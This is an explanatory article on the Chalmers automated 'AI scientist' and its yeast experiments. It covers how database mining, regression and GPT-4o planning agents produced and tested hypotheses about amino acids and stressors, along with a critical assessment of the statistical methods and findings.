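# What the Chalmers AI scientist found about yeast metabolism, including aminoadipate and formic acid

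## What did the Chalmers AI scientist report about yeast?

The Chalmers AI scientist is an automated research system at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. Its software searches yeast databases for patterns and turns them into hypotheses. Language models then draft experiments to test the hypotheses, and laboratory robots grow the yeast and take samples. The computer scientist Ross King and six co-workers built the system and used it to study how amino acids change the growth of brewer's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, exposed to harmful chemicals.

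In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) report three main findings about yeast growth, all of which they present as new. Arginine, an amino acid found in proteins, worsened the effect of caffeine. Glutamate, also found in proteins, worsened the effect of spermine, a nitrogen-rich molecule that cells also make. Aminoadipate, an amino acid that yeast makes on the way to lysine but that proteins do not contain, partly offset the effect of formic acid. For each millimole per litre of added amino acid, growth was 19.0% lower with arginine and caffeine, 4.6% lower with glutamate and spermine, and 7% higher with aminoadipate and formic acid than the separate effects of the two substances would give.

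These are also the only three of the group's nine hypotheses for which growth changed in the direction the system had predicted. In three others, the amino acid had a clear effect in the opposite direction. Lysine, for instance, protected yeast from a very concentrated sugar solution, although the system had predicted harm. In the remaining three, the effect was too small or too uncertain to support or contradict the prediction.

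About 60,000 database facts yielded 735 logic programs (rules that each describe a group of yeast strains by shared traits), and these yielded 1,933 hypotheses. The group assessed nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one against stored data. The 1,933 cover 16 of the amino acids found in proteins, but not aminoadipate. The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the data of an earlier experiment in the series, so the group assessed only eight of the 1,933, or about 0.4%. The system favoured the hypotheses with the largest weights in its statistical model, so the results for those eight are a poor guide to how the other 1,925 would fare.

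### Yeast, amino acids and resistance

Brewer's yeast and baker's yeast are the same species, a single-celled fungus. In *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing*, Brunnsåker (2025) gives the practical reasons biologists like it: it grows fast, costs little to keep, tolerates rough handling and is easy to modify genetically. Like all animals and plants, it is a eukaryote, an organism whose cells have a nucleus, and it shares much of their machinery for dividing cells and processing food. In 1996 it became the first eukaryote with a fully sequenced genome. It also suits a system that mines databases, because few organisms have so much well-organized data.

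Metabolites are the small molecules that the chemical reactions in a cell consume and produce, such as sugars, organic acids and amino acids. Metabolism is the network of those reactions. Twenty amino acids are the standard building blocks of proteins, but cells also use amino acids to store nitrogen, to make other molecules and to signal that food is plentiful. A change in the level of one amino acid can therefore affect processes other than protein production.

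The yeast strain in the Chalmers experiments can make all its amino acids from simpler ingredients, and the standard medium contained glucose and an ammonium salt but no amino acids. When the robots added arginine or glutamate, they increased the supply of something the cells already made in the amounts they needed. There is no general reason why that should help the cells.

Much of the information about yeast in the databases comes from gene-deletion strains, which researchers make by removing a single gene and growing a population of cells without it. Laboratories have built collections that cover most of the identified genes, with one strain per gene. Brunnsåker compares the approach to working out how a car functions, without a manual, by removing one part at a time and trying to drive. The car won't start without its battery, but it only gets louder without its muffler. A missing radiator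 might go unnoticed until the weather is hot. Many genes are like the radiator, in that a strain without one may grow perfectly well until somebody adds a stressor, meaning a chemical or condition that slows growth.

Resistance means how well yeast keeps growing despite a stressor, and it is always relative. In the databases, the comparison is between a deletion strain and ordinary yeast, so a strain with "decreased resistance" to lithium is one that lithium slows more than it slows cells with the gene intact. The Chalmers experiments compared cultures with and without a supplement, the amino acid under test. The cultures all had the same genes because they came from one reference strain, which lacks a single gene, HO, whose loss makes no difference under these conditions.

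In the database, strains that cope badly with some stressor also tend to have unusually high or low levels of some amino acid. This correlation doesn't guarantee that adding the amino acid to normal yeast will change how it copes, which is what the experiment tests. For the prediction to come true as intended, the supplement has to raise the level of the amino acid inside the cell, and the raised level has to alter resistance, but either step can fail. For example, a strain might be short of arginine and sensitive to lithium because the missing gene causes both, in which case extra arginine would do nothing for it.

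A nutrient changes yeast's resistance to a stressor if growth with both differs from the product of their separate effects. This difference is called the interaction. Seeing yeast grow worse with arginine and caffeine than with caffeine alone isn't enough to show one, because arginine might slow growth a little by itself. Suppose a stressor cuts growth to 50% of normal and a supplement alone cuts it to 90%. If they act independently, a culture with both should reach 45%. Growth of only 30% would mean the supplement had lowered resistance to the stressor, while 60% would mean it had raised it.

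A close parallel in genetics is Brunnsåker's example of two yeast genes, GAL3 and GAL80, in cells that live on the sugar galactose. Deleting GAL3 severely stunts growth, and deleting GAL80 has little or no effect. But a strain missing both genes grows, because deleting GAL80 cancels the damage from deleting GAL3. Biologists value such results because they reveal a connection between two parts that neither experiment alone would show. The Chalmers group was looking for the same sort of connection between a nutrient and a chemical.

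Under this definition, a supplement can harm yeast and still count as raising its resistance to a stressor, as long as the two together do less damage than the product of their separate effects predicts. Aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, and the "partial rescue" that Brunnsåker and colleagues report means that the combination was less harmful than that prediction.

### The people behind it

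The seven authors are Daniel Brunnsåker, Alexander Gower, Prajakta Naval, Erik Bjurström, Filip Kronström, Ievgeniia Tiukova and Ross King. All have posts at Chalmers, some in computer science and others in the life sciences. Tiukova has a second post at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, and King has one at the University of Cambridge. The authors also list the University of Gothenburg as an affiliation. A laboratory at the Charité hospital in Berlin supplied the yeast strains.

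Brunnsåker and Gower did the work as doctoral students of King. Brunnsåker wrote most of the code, designed and ran the experiments and drafted most of the paper. Gower writes in *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery* (2026) that he had a large part in designing the framework, including the software agents that generate and analyse hypotheses, and helped to design the databases that store them. The money came mainly from a British and a Swedish research council, Chalmers' own AI centre, and the Swedish research programme WASP, which the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation finances.

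King has pursued this idea for more than two decades. His first "robot scientist", Adam, also worked on yeast. His second, Eve, began as a drug discovery machine. With language models and automated reasoning added, Eve grew the cultures in the new study.

### When the findings appeared

The discoveries predate October 2026, when news of the system spread. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues' poster for WASP's 2025 winter conference, *Automated Generative Experimental Design via Relational Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, described the whole sequence from database to robot but included no yeast results. The first results appeared on 24 June 2025 in the group's first preprint, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, and its abstract includes the finding on glutamate and spermine. Since the group downloaded its source databases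 on 9 December 2024, that experiment most likely took place in the first half of 2025.

The measurements in the journal paper show that glutamate strengthens the damage that spermine does. The phrase "antagonistic effects" in that first abstract can therefore mislead, because in pharmacology an antagonist weakens the action of another substance. Later versions of the abstract have "growth inhibition" instead, so probably only the wording changed and not the result.

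The aminoadipate finding became public that autumn. The June abstract names no compound and includes only a general remark that measuring metabolites can help refine a hypothesis. Brunnsåker's doctoral thesis, which he defended on 21 October 2025 according to Chalmers University of Technology, includes the study as a manuscript under its present title. The thesis's summary of biological results gives arginine with caffeine and glutamate with spermine as examples. The revised preprint, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues' *Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge* (2025), mentions aminoadipate and formic acid in its abstract. Chalmers last updated its record of that preprint on 31 October 2025, so the last of the three main findings was public eleven months before the press covered it.

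The authors submitted the paper to the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* on 12 January 2026 and, after peer review, returned a revised version on 4 April. The journal gives the acceptance date as 15 May, but Gower gives it as 8 May. The paper appeared that summer in volume 23, issue 240. Its typeset pages are dated 26 June 2026, and a copy of the published version was in circulation by 21 August.

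Chalmers announced the study on 30 September 2026, at least forty days after publication and fifteen months after the first preprint. The announcement, Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026), focuses far more on the machine than on the yeast. It mentions none of the amino acids or stressors, so readers have to go to the paper to learn what the discoveries were. In the announcement, Tiukova compares the system to a self-driving car, and King expects autonomous laboratories to investigate living systems much faster than people can today. Both say such systems will, for now, support scientists rather than replace them.

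The press coverage was similar. On 1 October, the Swedish trade publication Evertiq published *Chalmers AI-robot kan forska helt själv* (2026) ("Chalmers AI robot can do research entirely by itself"). Euronews published *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026) in twelve languages a day later, with the more careful phrase "minimal human input" in its summary.

Brunnsåker and colleagues state that the AI scientist's workflow is not fully automated. People prepared the stock solutions, carried some of the plates and data files between machines, and checked every proposed experiment for safety before the robots could start. They also set the limits of the search, including which kinds of facts went into the database and which chemicals were available. The choice of chemicals directly shaped one of the main findings, because the system chose aminoadipate as the highest-ranked compound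 that the laboratory had in stock.

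## Where did the 1,933 hypotheses come from?

The 1,933 hypotheses came from database mining and a statistical regression. The group's software collected facts about yeast genes, searched them for traits that groups of deletion strains share, and calculated which traits go along with high or low levels of particular amino acids. The system used its language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only after the hypotheses had been produced, to explain each chosen one in English and draft an experiment for it. GPT-4o also suggested possible biological mechanisms, but Brunnsåker and colleagues made little use of them.

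The mining method is much older than today's language models. King and two co-authors described WARMR, the search algorithm behind this step, in 2001 as a tool for finding patterns in chemical data. The Chalmers group had also already used the method on yeast. In *Interpreting protein abundance in Saccharomyces cerevisiae through relational learning*, Brunnsåker, Kronström and colleagues (2024) mined yeast databases for rules and used them to predict the levels of 2,292 proteins. *Genesis* (Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2024), a progress report on a planned robot laboratory with a thousand miniature bioreactors, presents that protein study as a demonstration of what the group's databases could do. The new study examined amino acids instead of proteins and added the experiments.

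### A database of 60,000 facts

The facts came from four public resources. The Saccharomyces Genome Database, a curated collection of published results on yeast genes, supplied the traits of the deletion strains. ChEBI, a reference dictionary of small molecules, supplied standard names for the chemicals. STITCH supplied interactions between proteins and chemicals. Yeast9, a community-built model of yeast metabolism, supplied links between genes and chemical reactions.

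Gower says the group designed the system backwards, starting with the laboratory hardware because it was the hardest part to change. The hardware determined which experiments were possible, and the experiments determined the form of the hypotheses: a higher or lower level of an amino acid leads to some trait. The group therefore kept only traits that its equipment could address, such as resistance to a chemical, the build-up of a compound or sensitivity to an environment. Resistance to chemicals became the main material, although the 2024 protein study had excluded it because it depends on the dose.

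The group also kept only facts from systematic mutation sets, such as the collections with one deletion strain per gene. The later steps treat a missing fact as a "no", so a strain counts as not sensitive to lithium if the database has no record that it is. This assumption is safer when a laboratory has run the same test on the whole collection than when it has tested only a few genes of interest.

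The group wrote the remaining facts, about 60,000 of them, in Datalog, a programming language for logical statements. Each fact consists of a relation and the things it connects. One fact might connect a strain, the trait "decreased resistance", a chemical and an experimental condition, while another connects the chemical to its name. Software can follow these links from strain to chemical to concentration and find every strain that meets several criteria. Data from different laboratories can be searched together because the Saccharomyces Genome Database describes traits in a controlled vocabulary, the Ascomycete Phenotype Ontology, which separates the feature observed, such as resistance to a chemical, from the direction of the change compared with ordinary yeast.

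### How the search builds a rule

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules that, combined with background knowledge, account for a set of examples. In the strict version, the rule and the background knowledge together must imply every example and no counter-example, and the background knowledge must not imply the examples by itself. Brunnsåker used a looser version, in which a rule has to cover some of the examples and avoid contradiction. The examples were the deleted genes, each standing for one strain, and the background knowledge was the Datalog database.

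The result of this search is a set of logic programs. One of them, about lithium, led to hypothesis 6 in the paper's numbering. It has four parts:

- `Cells(A)`: the program describes yeast cells, with the label A.
- `ExhibitsPhenotype(A, Decreased Resistance, B, C)`: cells A have decreased resistance to a chemical B under a condition C.
- `CompoundName(B, Lithium(+1))`: chemical B is the lithium ion, which carries one positive charge.
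- `Condition(C, Treatment: 0.1M Lithium Chloride)`: condition C is treatment with lithium chloride at 0.1 moles per litre.

The letters are variables, and each letter stands for the same thing wherever it appears. A strain satisfies the program if facts in the database make all the conditions true. The program picks out strains that cope less well with 0.1 molar lithium chloride than ordinary yeast does.

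WARMR finds such programs level by level, from the general to the specific. A search could begin with strains that have decreased resistance to anything, narrow them to those with decreased resistance to lithium, and then add the concentration. At every level, the algorithm counts the strains that still fit each description and discards descriptions that fit too few. Adding a condition never makes the group larger, so every more specific version of a discarded description would also fit too few, and the algorithm can skip them all. Without this shortcut, there would quickly be too many combinations to check.

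The surviving patterns are usually called "frequent", though a pattern can qualify by covering very few examples. In the 2024 protein study, which had its own settings, a pattern needed to cover only 0.025% of the examples. In a collection of about 4,600 strains, that is just over one strain.

The group ran a simplified version of WARMR in Aleph, a program for inductive logic programming. Aleph started from the 25 genes with the most recorded traits. For an example, it builds a "bottom clause", the most specific description the database allows, and then assembles simpler descriptions from parts of that clause. These descriptions can also fit other strains, but they would not include a trait that none of the strains for these 25 genes has. The search therefore favours the traits of well-studied genes.

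It produced 735 logic programs, none of which was yet a hypothesis. Brunnsåker points out in the thesis that a mined pattern only describes which examples it covers and has no testable implication. Knowing that some strains are sensitive to lithium, for example, doesn't suggest an experiment. To form hypotheses, the group needed to connect the strains to something it could change, and it chose amino acids.

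### Amino acid levels in 4,678 strains

The amino acid data came from the laboratory that later supplied the yeast for the Chalmers experiments. For *Functional Metabolomics Describes the Yeast Biosynthetic Regulome* (2016), Mülleder, Calvani and colleagues grew 4,913 deletion strains and measured the amino acids inside the cells during exponential growth. They analysed 4,678 strains. Like the strain in the Chalmers experiments, these strains could make all their own amino acids, and they grew in a medium that contained none.

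Mülleder and colleagues found that 1,519 of the deletions, about 32%, significantly changed the amino acid profile. Arginine varied most between strains, with a standard deviation of 34% of its average level, compared with about 6% for threonine, valine and isoleucine.

General ill health is unlikely to explain most of the links between stressor sensitivity and amino acid levels, but it could explain some of them. Sickly strains might be sensitive to every stressor and have odd amino acid levels simply because they grow badly. In these data, however, growth rate correlated only weakly with the level of any amino acid across the collection (an absolute rank correlation below 0.15), although several of the slowest-growing strains did have altered profiles.

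The amino acids were measured in strains growing without any stressor, a limitation that affects everything that follows. For example, a lithium-sensitive strain's low arginine was measured without lithium, and its sensitivity was measured in a different experiment, often in a different laboratory. No experiment behind the hypotheses measured amino acids and resistance in the same culture.

### Turning rules into a regression

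A regression takes a table of numbers as input, so propositionalization turns each logic program into a column of ones and zeros. Each strain has a row, with a 1 in the column if it satisfies the program and a 0 if it does not. In the lithium column, strains with a recorded sensitivity to 0.1 molar lithium chloride have a 1 and all others have a 0.

Of the 735 programs, 390 mapped uniquely to strains in the amino acid dataset. Different programs can match exactly the same strains, which gives them identical columns that a regression cannot distinguish. When this happened, the group kept the most detailed program. For example, if every lithium-sensitive strain in the database had been tested at 0.1 molar, the programs with and without the concentration would match the same strains, and the group would keep the one with the concentration. A concentration in a hypothesis may therefore reflect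 how an earlier screen was run, and does not necessarily mean that the effect is specific to that dose.

For each amino acid, the software then fitted a linear model:

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₃₉₀x₃₉₀

Here ŷ is the predicted level of the amino acid in a strain, and each x is 1 if the strain satisfies a particular program and 0 if it doesn't. β₀ is the prediction for a strain that satisfies none of the programs. Each other coefficient is how much the prediction changes when a strain satisfies the corresponding program and everything else stays the same. If the lithium program's coefficient in the arginine model were −8, the model would predict 8 units less arginine in a lithium-sensitive strain than in an otherwise identical one.

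Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. With 390 overlapping columns it would give nearly every program some weight, much of it noise. The group used an elastic net, which adds two penalties for large coefficients and minimizes, in its general form:

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ₁Σ|β| + λ₂Σβ²

The first sum runs over the strains and compares the measured level y with the prediction. The other two sums run over the programs and are penalties, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂. The penalty on absolute size pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those programs from the model. The penalty on squares spreads the weight among programs that cover similar strains, whereas the first penalty alone might keep only one of them, more or less arbitrarily.

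The software used tenfold cross-validation. It split the strains into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and checked its predictions on the tenth, repeating this until it had checked against every part. It then averaged the coefficients from the ten fits. The group dropped any amino acid that the model predicted worse than guessing the average would, which left sixteen. The four missing from the standard twenty are cysteine, glycine, phenylalanine and tryptophan. The 2024 protein study drew nineteen amino acids from the same dataset, so three of these four probably failed the check.

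Doing better than the average is an easy standard. In the protein study, where the group used a more flexible learning algorithm, mined rules explained about a third of the variation in the best-predicted protein and much less in most others. An amino acid model could meet the standard while explaining far less than a third of the variation.

### Why 1,933?

Each nonzero coefficient counted as one hypothesis because it supplied all the parts of the fixed form: an amino acid, a trait, and a plus or minus sign for the direction of the link. The 390 programs and 16 amino acids made 6,240 possible pairs, and the elastic net kept 1,933 of them, or about 31%.

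Heavier penalties would have left fewer hypotheses, and lighter ones more. Because the coefficients were averaged over ten fits, a program that dropped out of nine and kept a tiny weight in the tenth would still yield a hypothesis. A non-zero coefficient does not establish statistical significance, and many of the 1,933 hypotheses may rest on very faint associations.

To rank them, the group rescaled the coefficients so that the largest had a size of 1, presumably for each amino acid separately. The system later used these weights to choose what to test. We can use them to find the trait most strongly linked to arginine, but if each amino acid has its own scale, we can't tell whether that link is stronger than the strongest one for valine.

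The most common type of hypothesis combined a chemical stressor with a nutrient, and the group tested only this type in its experiments. But some of the 1,933 concerned traits in the database other than resistance to a chemical, such as the build-up of compounds. Hypotheses about those traits could be circular. If the record of which strains accumulate lysine came from the same measurements being predicted, a program about those strains would predict lysine levels very well without revealing anything new. The 2024 protein study removed facts that came from the datasets it was trying to predict. The main text of the journal paper doesn't describe such a step. The hypotheses about stressors would be largely unaffected either way.

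### One trait, several amino acids

Many of the 1,933 hypotheses share a logic program, although Brunnsåker and colleagues call them "independent". They came from 390 programs, an average of about five amino acids per program. Hypotheses 3 and 9, for example, both start from the same program, which picks out strains with decreased resistance to formic acid. Its coefficient was positive for both glutamate and proline, so one group of strains led to two predictions, that glutamate makes yeast more sensitive to formic acid and that proline does.

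In the thesis, Brunnsåker charts this overlap for every pair of the 16 amino acids, separating programs with the same sign for both from those with opposite signs. The percentage of overlap depends on which amino acid's programs it is measured against. If one amino acid had 200 programs and another had 50, and they shared 40, that would be 20% of the first set and 80% of the second. The totals alone imply substantial overlap. A program with links to five amino acids connects each of them to four of the other fifteen, so on average an amino acid shares at least 26% of its programs with any given other one. The figure rises if some programs have many more links than others.

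One reason for this is that many amino acids rise and fall together across the deletion strains, as Mülleder and colleagues found. Arginine, histidine and lysine do so, and cells keep all three mainly in the same storage compartment. Glutamine and glutamate, which both carry nitrogen for other reactions, form another group. A trait associated with low arginine will therefore often be associated with low lysine too, and only small differences between strains are available to the regression for separating their effects. If an amino acid does affect resistance, the one in the hypothesis could be a different one that varies with it.

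### From the lithium rule to a prediction

For the lithium program, the coefficient in the arginine model was negative, which appears in the paper as "− Arginine" in front of the program. This means that strains with decreased resistance to lithium tend to contain less arginine. The robots tested the prediction that adding arginine to normal yeast would make it more resistant to lithium. Getting from that association to this prediction takes three steps, and the data support none of them directly.

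The first step reverses the direction of the regression. The model predicts arginine from lithium sensitivity, but in the hypothesis, less arginine in the cell leads to less resistance to lithium. A regression works equally well whichever one causes the other, since it only needs the two to occur together.

The next step is to treat the association as causal. In the group's formal notation, the arrow in a hypothesis means that bringing about the first state will lead to the second, and that the second will not appear without the first. But the missing gene may cause both the low arginine and the sensitivity, for instance by damaging the storage compartment that arginine shares with histidine and lysine.

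The last step inverts the hypothesis. The robots had no simple way to lower arginine in normal yeast, but they could easily add it, so the experiment tested whether more arginine leads to more resistance. However, too little arginine could reduce resistance without extra arginine increasing it. The inverse follows only if the relationship is roughly linear and continues above the normal level, and the evidence for the lithium rule came from strains with less arginine than usual. Hypotheses 1 and 4, on arginine with caffeine and glutamine with acetic acid, needed the same reversal.

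Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge the assumption of linearity, and defend it as a simplification that keeps the hypotheses easy to interpret. They also acknowledge an assumption about what the measurements represent. The 2016 data contain levels, meaning how much of an amino acid was in the cell at one moment, but its effect on resistance might depend on flux, the rate at which the cell makes it and uses it up. Flux can differ while the level stays the same, just as the water in a bath stays at the same height whether the tap and the drain are both barely open or both wide open. A strain might have a normal level of arginine but use it twice as fast as other strains, and the regression would not detect the difference. Adding arginine could also speed up the reactions that consume it and change resistance without any lasting rise in its level. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that flux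 measurements and models of change over time could help, but would make the hypotheses harder to understand.

In the lithium experiment, the added arginine built up inside the cells at the higher dose but made little difference to their resistance.

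## How was a hypothesis tested?

Hypothesis 1, which concerns caffeine, also used arginine as the supplement. In the yeast databases, strains with increased resistance to caffeine tend to contain less arginine, so the system predicted that extra arginine would make normal yeast more sensitive to caffeine, and it did. Of the nine hypotheses, only this one met all three of the group's criteria: the supplement built up inside the cells, resistance changed in the predicted direction, and the negative control (a different amino acid that the regression does not link to the trait) had a weaker effect.

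### Choosing the hypothesis

Brunnsåker and colleagues write that, for each amino acid, the system selected the hypothesis with the highest weight, meaning the largest regression coefficient. With 16 amino acids, this rule should have led to 16 experiments. The group ran seven experiments on hypotheses from the pool of 1,933, covering only five amino acids: arginine, glutamate, glutamine, lysine and proline. Two experiments tested arginine, one with caffeine and one with lithium, and two tested glutamate, one with spermine and one with formic acid.

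The paper doesn't explain why the other eleven amino acids weren't tested, or how one amino acid could have two highest-weighted hypotheses. The five that were tested probably weren't chosen by weight. If the group rescaled the coefficients separately for each amino acid, as seems likely, every top hypothesis had a weight of exactly 1 and all sixteen tied. The system also didn't take the strongest positive and strongest negative link for each amino acid, because both arginine hypotheses came from negative coefficients and both glutamate hypotheses came from positive ones.

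Practical limits may account for much of the gap. The laboratory needed the stressor in stock, and every plan had to pass a safety review, so if a top-ranked hypothesis involved a dangerous or unavailable chemical, the group would have had to choose a lower-ranked one. Brunnsåker also writes in the thesis that an automated scientist would ideally weigh how much an experiment could reveal against its cost. The group did this only "softly", by prompting a language model, for instance to select the hypothesis likely to be most informative. The model was trained on a good deal of yeast biology, so its choices could also have favoured hypotheses that already looked plausible.

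### Why some experiments tested the inverse

The original hypothesis was that less arginine leads to more resistance. The caffeine experiment, like the lithium one, tested the inverse, whether more arginine leads to less resistance. To test the original, the group would have had to lower the arginine by deleting a gene or blocking an enzyme, and either could change much else in the cell. The success with caffeine therefore leaves open whether yeast short of arginine tolerates caffeine better.

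### Three jobs for a language model

GPT-4o (the 6 August 2024 version) did three separate jobs, and the group calls the model in each job an agent. The planning agent received the hypothesis and a standard text on the scientific background, the available protocols and the limits of the laboratory. It explained the hypothesis and wrote a basic plan for an experiment, and the software had it produce several versions. The selecting agent picked the best version based on relevance to yeast physiology, safety and how closely it followed the standard text. The formalizing agent converted the plan from English into JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Software checked the JSON file against the original hypothesis and instructions, and the agent could redo a faulty file up to three times.

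Gower reports that dividing the work among agents made it more reliable. The thesis includes an English version of hypothesis 1, in which cells with less arginine resist caffeine "due to altered metabolic pathways that enhance stress response mechanisms". This explanation would fit almost any amino acid and any stressor, and it doesn't specify a pathway that an experiment could check.

The experimental plan mattered more than the explanation, but GPT-4o mainly had to choose the doses. The hypothesis had already supplied the amino acid and the stressor, and the regression had supplied candidates for the negative control. For hypothesis 1, the plan used 5 mM caffeine (5 millimoles per litre, roughly twice the strength of filter coffee) and two doses of arginine, 0.1 mM and 5 mM. The group wrote in the abstract of *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and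 Experimental Validation* that language models automate "parts of experimental design", which is a fair description.

Language models sometimes produce false statements, but Gower argues that this need not matter much for choosing experiments, because laboratory tests show whether a hypothesis holds. This argument works better for hypotheses than for experimental plans, because a hypothesis based on an invented fact will usually fail its test, while a badly chosen dose can make the test uninformative. Brunnsåker warns that a language model may propose experiments that are correct in form but scientifically infeasible, and recommends validating them carefully before acting on them.

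Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary rule-based software could have done some of these jobs. They used a language model because it was quicker to set up and could connect an abstract rule to concrete laboratory work. The group tested only simple hypotheses. The model had trouble with more complicated ones, such as those that combine several conditions, and sometimes confused the direction of an effect.

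### The negative control

Any amino acid gives yeast some extra nitrogen and may change the acidity of the medium, so if arginine makes caffeine more harmful, the effect might not be specific to arginine. The negative control was meant to detect such general effects. The software automatically chose an amino acid whose coefficient for the same logic program was zero, which for the caffeine program was alanine, at 5 mM.

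A zero coefficient is weak evidence that an amino acid has no effect. It means only that caffeine resistance did not help the regression predict alanine levels across the deletion strains. The strains grew without added alanine, and nobody had established that adding it has no effect on caffeine-treated yeast. As a control, alanine can therefore show whether arginine's effect is larger than another amino acid's, but not how large the effect of adding amino acids in general would be.

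### Twenty hours on a plate

Each of the eight new experiments had its own microwell plate, a plastic tray of tiny wells that each hold one culture. The caffeine plate had eight groups. Four contained no caffeine: one with nothing added, one with 0.1 mM arginine, one with 5 mM arginine and one with 5 mM alanine. The other four had the same additions plus 5 mM caffeine.

Each plate had room for up to ten cultures in each of eight groups, or 80 in total. This matches the number of mass spectrometer measurements. There were 976, including 336 on reference samples, which leaves 640 for the experiments, or 80 for each of the eight plates. The ten cultures in a group are replicates, and they show how much growth varies between wells with the same contents. Since they all grew on one plate in one run, they cannot show how much the result would vary if somebody repeated the experiment on another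 day.

A well's position on the plate can affect growth, for example because those near the edge lose more water. A program called PLAID designed a layout that reduces the risk of confusing such effects with those of the chemicals. Other software turned the layout and the plan into a list of volumes, and a liquid-handling robot, the Hamilton Microlab Star, filled the wells from bottles of stock solution.

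The yeast was the reference strain without HO, a gene that lets yeast switch between its two mating types. The medium had no amino acids and contained 2% glucose, ammonium sulphate and the antibiotic ampicillin, which acts on bacteria but not on yeast.

The robotic system Eve then grew the cultures for 20 hours while a plate reader repeatedly measured their cloudiness. A robot then transferred the samples into methanol at −80°C, which stops the cells' chemistry almost at once. A centrifuge spun the cells to the bottom of the wells, and a robot extracted their small molecules with hot ethanol for the mass spectrometer.

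### What people still did

People prepared stock solutions, refilled supplies, and moved some plates and data files. They also made the reference samples for the mass spectrometer by hand, growing yeast overnight, stopping its metabolism in cold methanol and extracting its metabolites in boiling ethanol.

Human reviewers checked each plan for safety after the selecting agent chose it and before the formalizing agent converted it. This was the only routine human task that could change which hypotheses reached the laboratory. Brunnsåker and colleagues do not report how many plans, if any, the reviewers rejected.

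The authors write that the system needs no intellectual input from people "beyond defining the framework's scope and limitations". That exception is broad, since people limited the search and chose the prompts, the 20-hour growth period and the statistical model used to judge the results. Once those choices were made, the system could go from a logic program to a finished analysis with no human decisions except the safety review. The authors think that better robotics and laboratory layouts could remove the need for manual transfers. They also suggest that more software agents could check plans against chemical safety databases, but describe this as still under development.

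### Did the arginine get into the cells?

The mass spectrometer separated molecules by their mass, their charge and how they moved through a gas, which depends on their shape. AutonoMS, software the group had developed earlier, ran the instrument and picked out the signals. The robots injected the samples in random order, and the software used regular measurements of reference samples to correct for drift in the instrument. Brunnsåker and colleagues have published the raw data, which is about 24 gigabytes.

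To check whether arginine had accumulated inside the cells, the software compared the arginine signal between groups with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. This test ranks the samples by signal and calculates whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain, so a single extreme value has little influence. Arginine was significantly higher in cells given 5 mM (p < 0.01).

The comparison included only cultures without caffeine. It shows that yeast takes up arginine under ordinary conditions, but caffeine might change how much arginine enters the cells or how quickly they use it. The samples also came from the end of the 20 hours, after most of the growth that the experiment was meant to explain. The paper's main text doesn't mention washing the cells before extraction, so traces of the arginine-rich medium may have added slightly to the signal.

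The researchers also had software try to identify which of the eight groups a sample came from, using its whole metabolic profile. In Brunnsåker's charts for the caffeine, spermine and glutamate–formic acid experiments, the software scored between 0.48 and 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.13. The chemicals changed metabolism in recognizable ways, but many profiles overlapped, so the journal paper's phrase "high model reliability" is generous.

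### From cloudiness to one number

Yeast cells scatter light, so a culture becomes cloudier as it grows. Plotting cloudiness against time gives a growth curve. The software subtracted the background, using the three nearest wells without yeast, and smoothed the curve. It then calculated the area under the curve (AUC) by dividing that area into thin slices and adding them up.

A culture can have a low AUC because it started growing late, grew slowly or stopped early. Caffeine lowered the AUC by 53.4%, but we can't tell from that figure alone which of these happened. The AUC is still a sensible choice for an automated system because no person has to decide where a growth phase begins or ends.

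Before the analysis, the software removed outliers based on three features of each curve: the logarithm of the AUC, the final cloudiness, and the total up-and-down movement, which reveals jumps caused by bubbles, for example. For each feature, it calculated the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance between a value and the median. It excluded any well more than three MADs from the median on any feature, and reported the exclusion. The software presumably compared wells within each group, since otherwise it might have discarded cultures just because caffeine had slowed their growth.

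Three MADs can be a fairly strict limit. In bell-shaped data, three unadjusted MADs equal about two standard deviations, and roughly one normal value in 23 lies further out. Many programs multiply the MAD by about 1.5 to make it comparable with a standard deviation, which makes exclusions much rarer. The paper's main text does not specify which version the group used.

### The growth model

The software then fitted a model to the AUCs of all the remaining wells on the plate:

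ln(AUC) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂S + b₃TS + b₄N + b₅TN

Here ln is the natural logarithm. T is 1 if the well contains the stressor and 0 if it doesn't, S is the concentration of the supplement in mM, and N is 1 if the well contains the negative control. The coefficient b₀ describes untreated yeast, b₁ the effect of the stressor, and b₂ the effect of each mM of supplement. The coefficient b₃ is the interaction between stressor and supplement, and applies only when both are present. The last two coefficients describe the negative control, first without the stressor and then with it.

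The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so a model that adds effects on the log scale multiplies them on the ordinary scale. For a well with the stressor and d mM of supplement, the same equation becomes:

AUC = untreated AUC × t × sᵈ × iᵈ

In this version, t is the factor for the stressor, s is the factor for each mM of supplement, and i is the interaction factor for each mM. A factor of 1 means no effect. As factors, the published percentages are 0.466 for caffeine (−53.4%), 0.975 per mM for arginine (−2.5% per mM), and 0.81 per mM for the interaction (−19.0% per mM).

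Effects per mM therefore compound. At 5 mM of arginine, the interaction multiplies growth by 0.81 five times, which gives 0.35, a reduction of 65% rather than 95% (five times 19%). Two details in Brunnsåker's thesis support this reading. The chart labels include "Supplementation (per mM)", so the model treated the dose as a number and not as a category such as "low" or "high". The caffeine chart also includes the interaction at 5 mM, and its axis labels stop at −60%. An effect of −65% fits just past the last label, but −95% would need a longer axis.

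With these factors, the model gives the following growth at 5 mM arginine:

| Culture | Calculation | AUC, as % of untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine alone | 0.975⁵ | 88 |
| Caffeine alone | 0.466 | 47 |
| Both, if their effects were independent | 0.466 × 0.975⁵ | 41 |
| Both, with the interaction | 0.466 × 0.975⁵ × 0.81⁵ | 14 |

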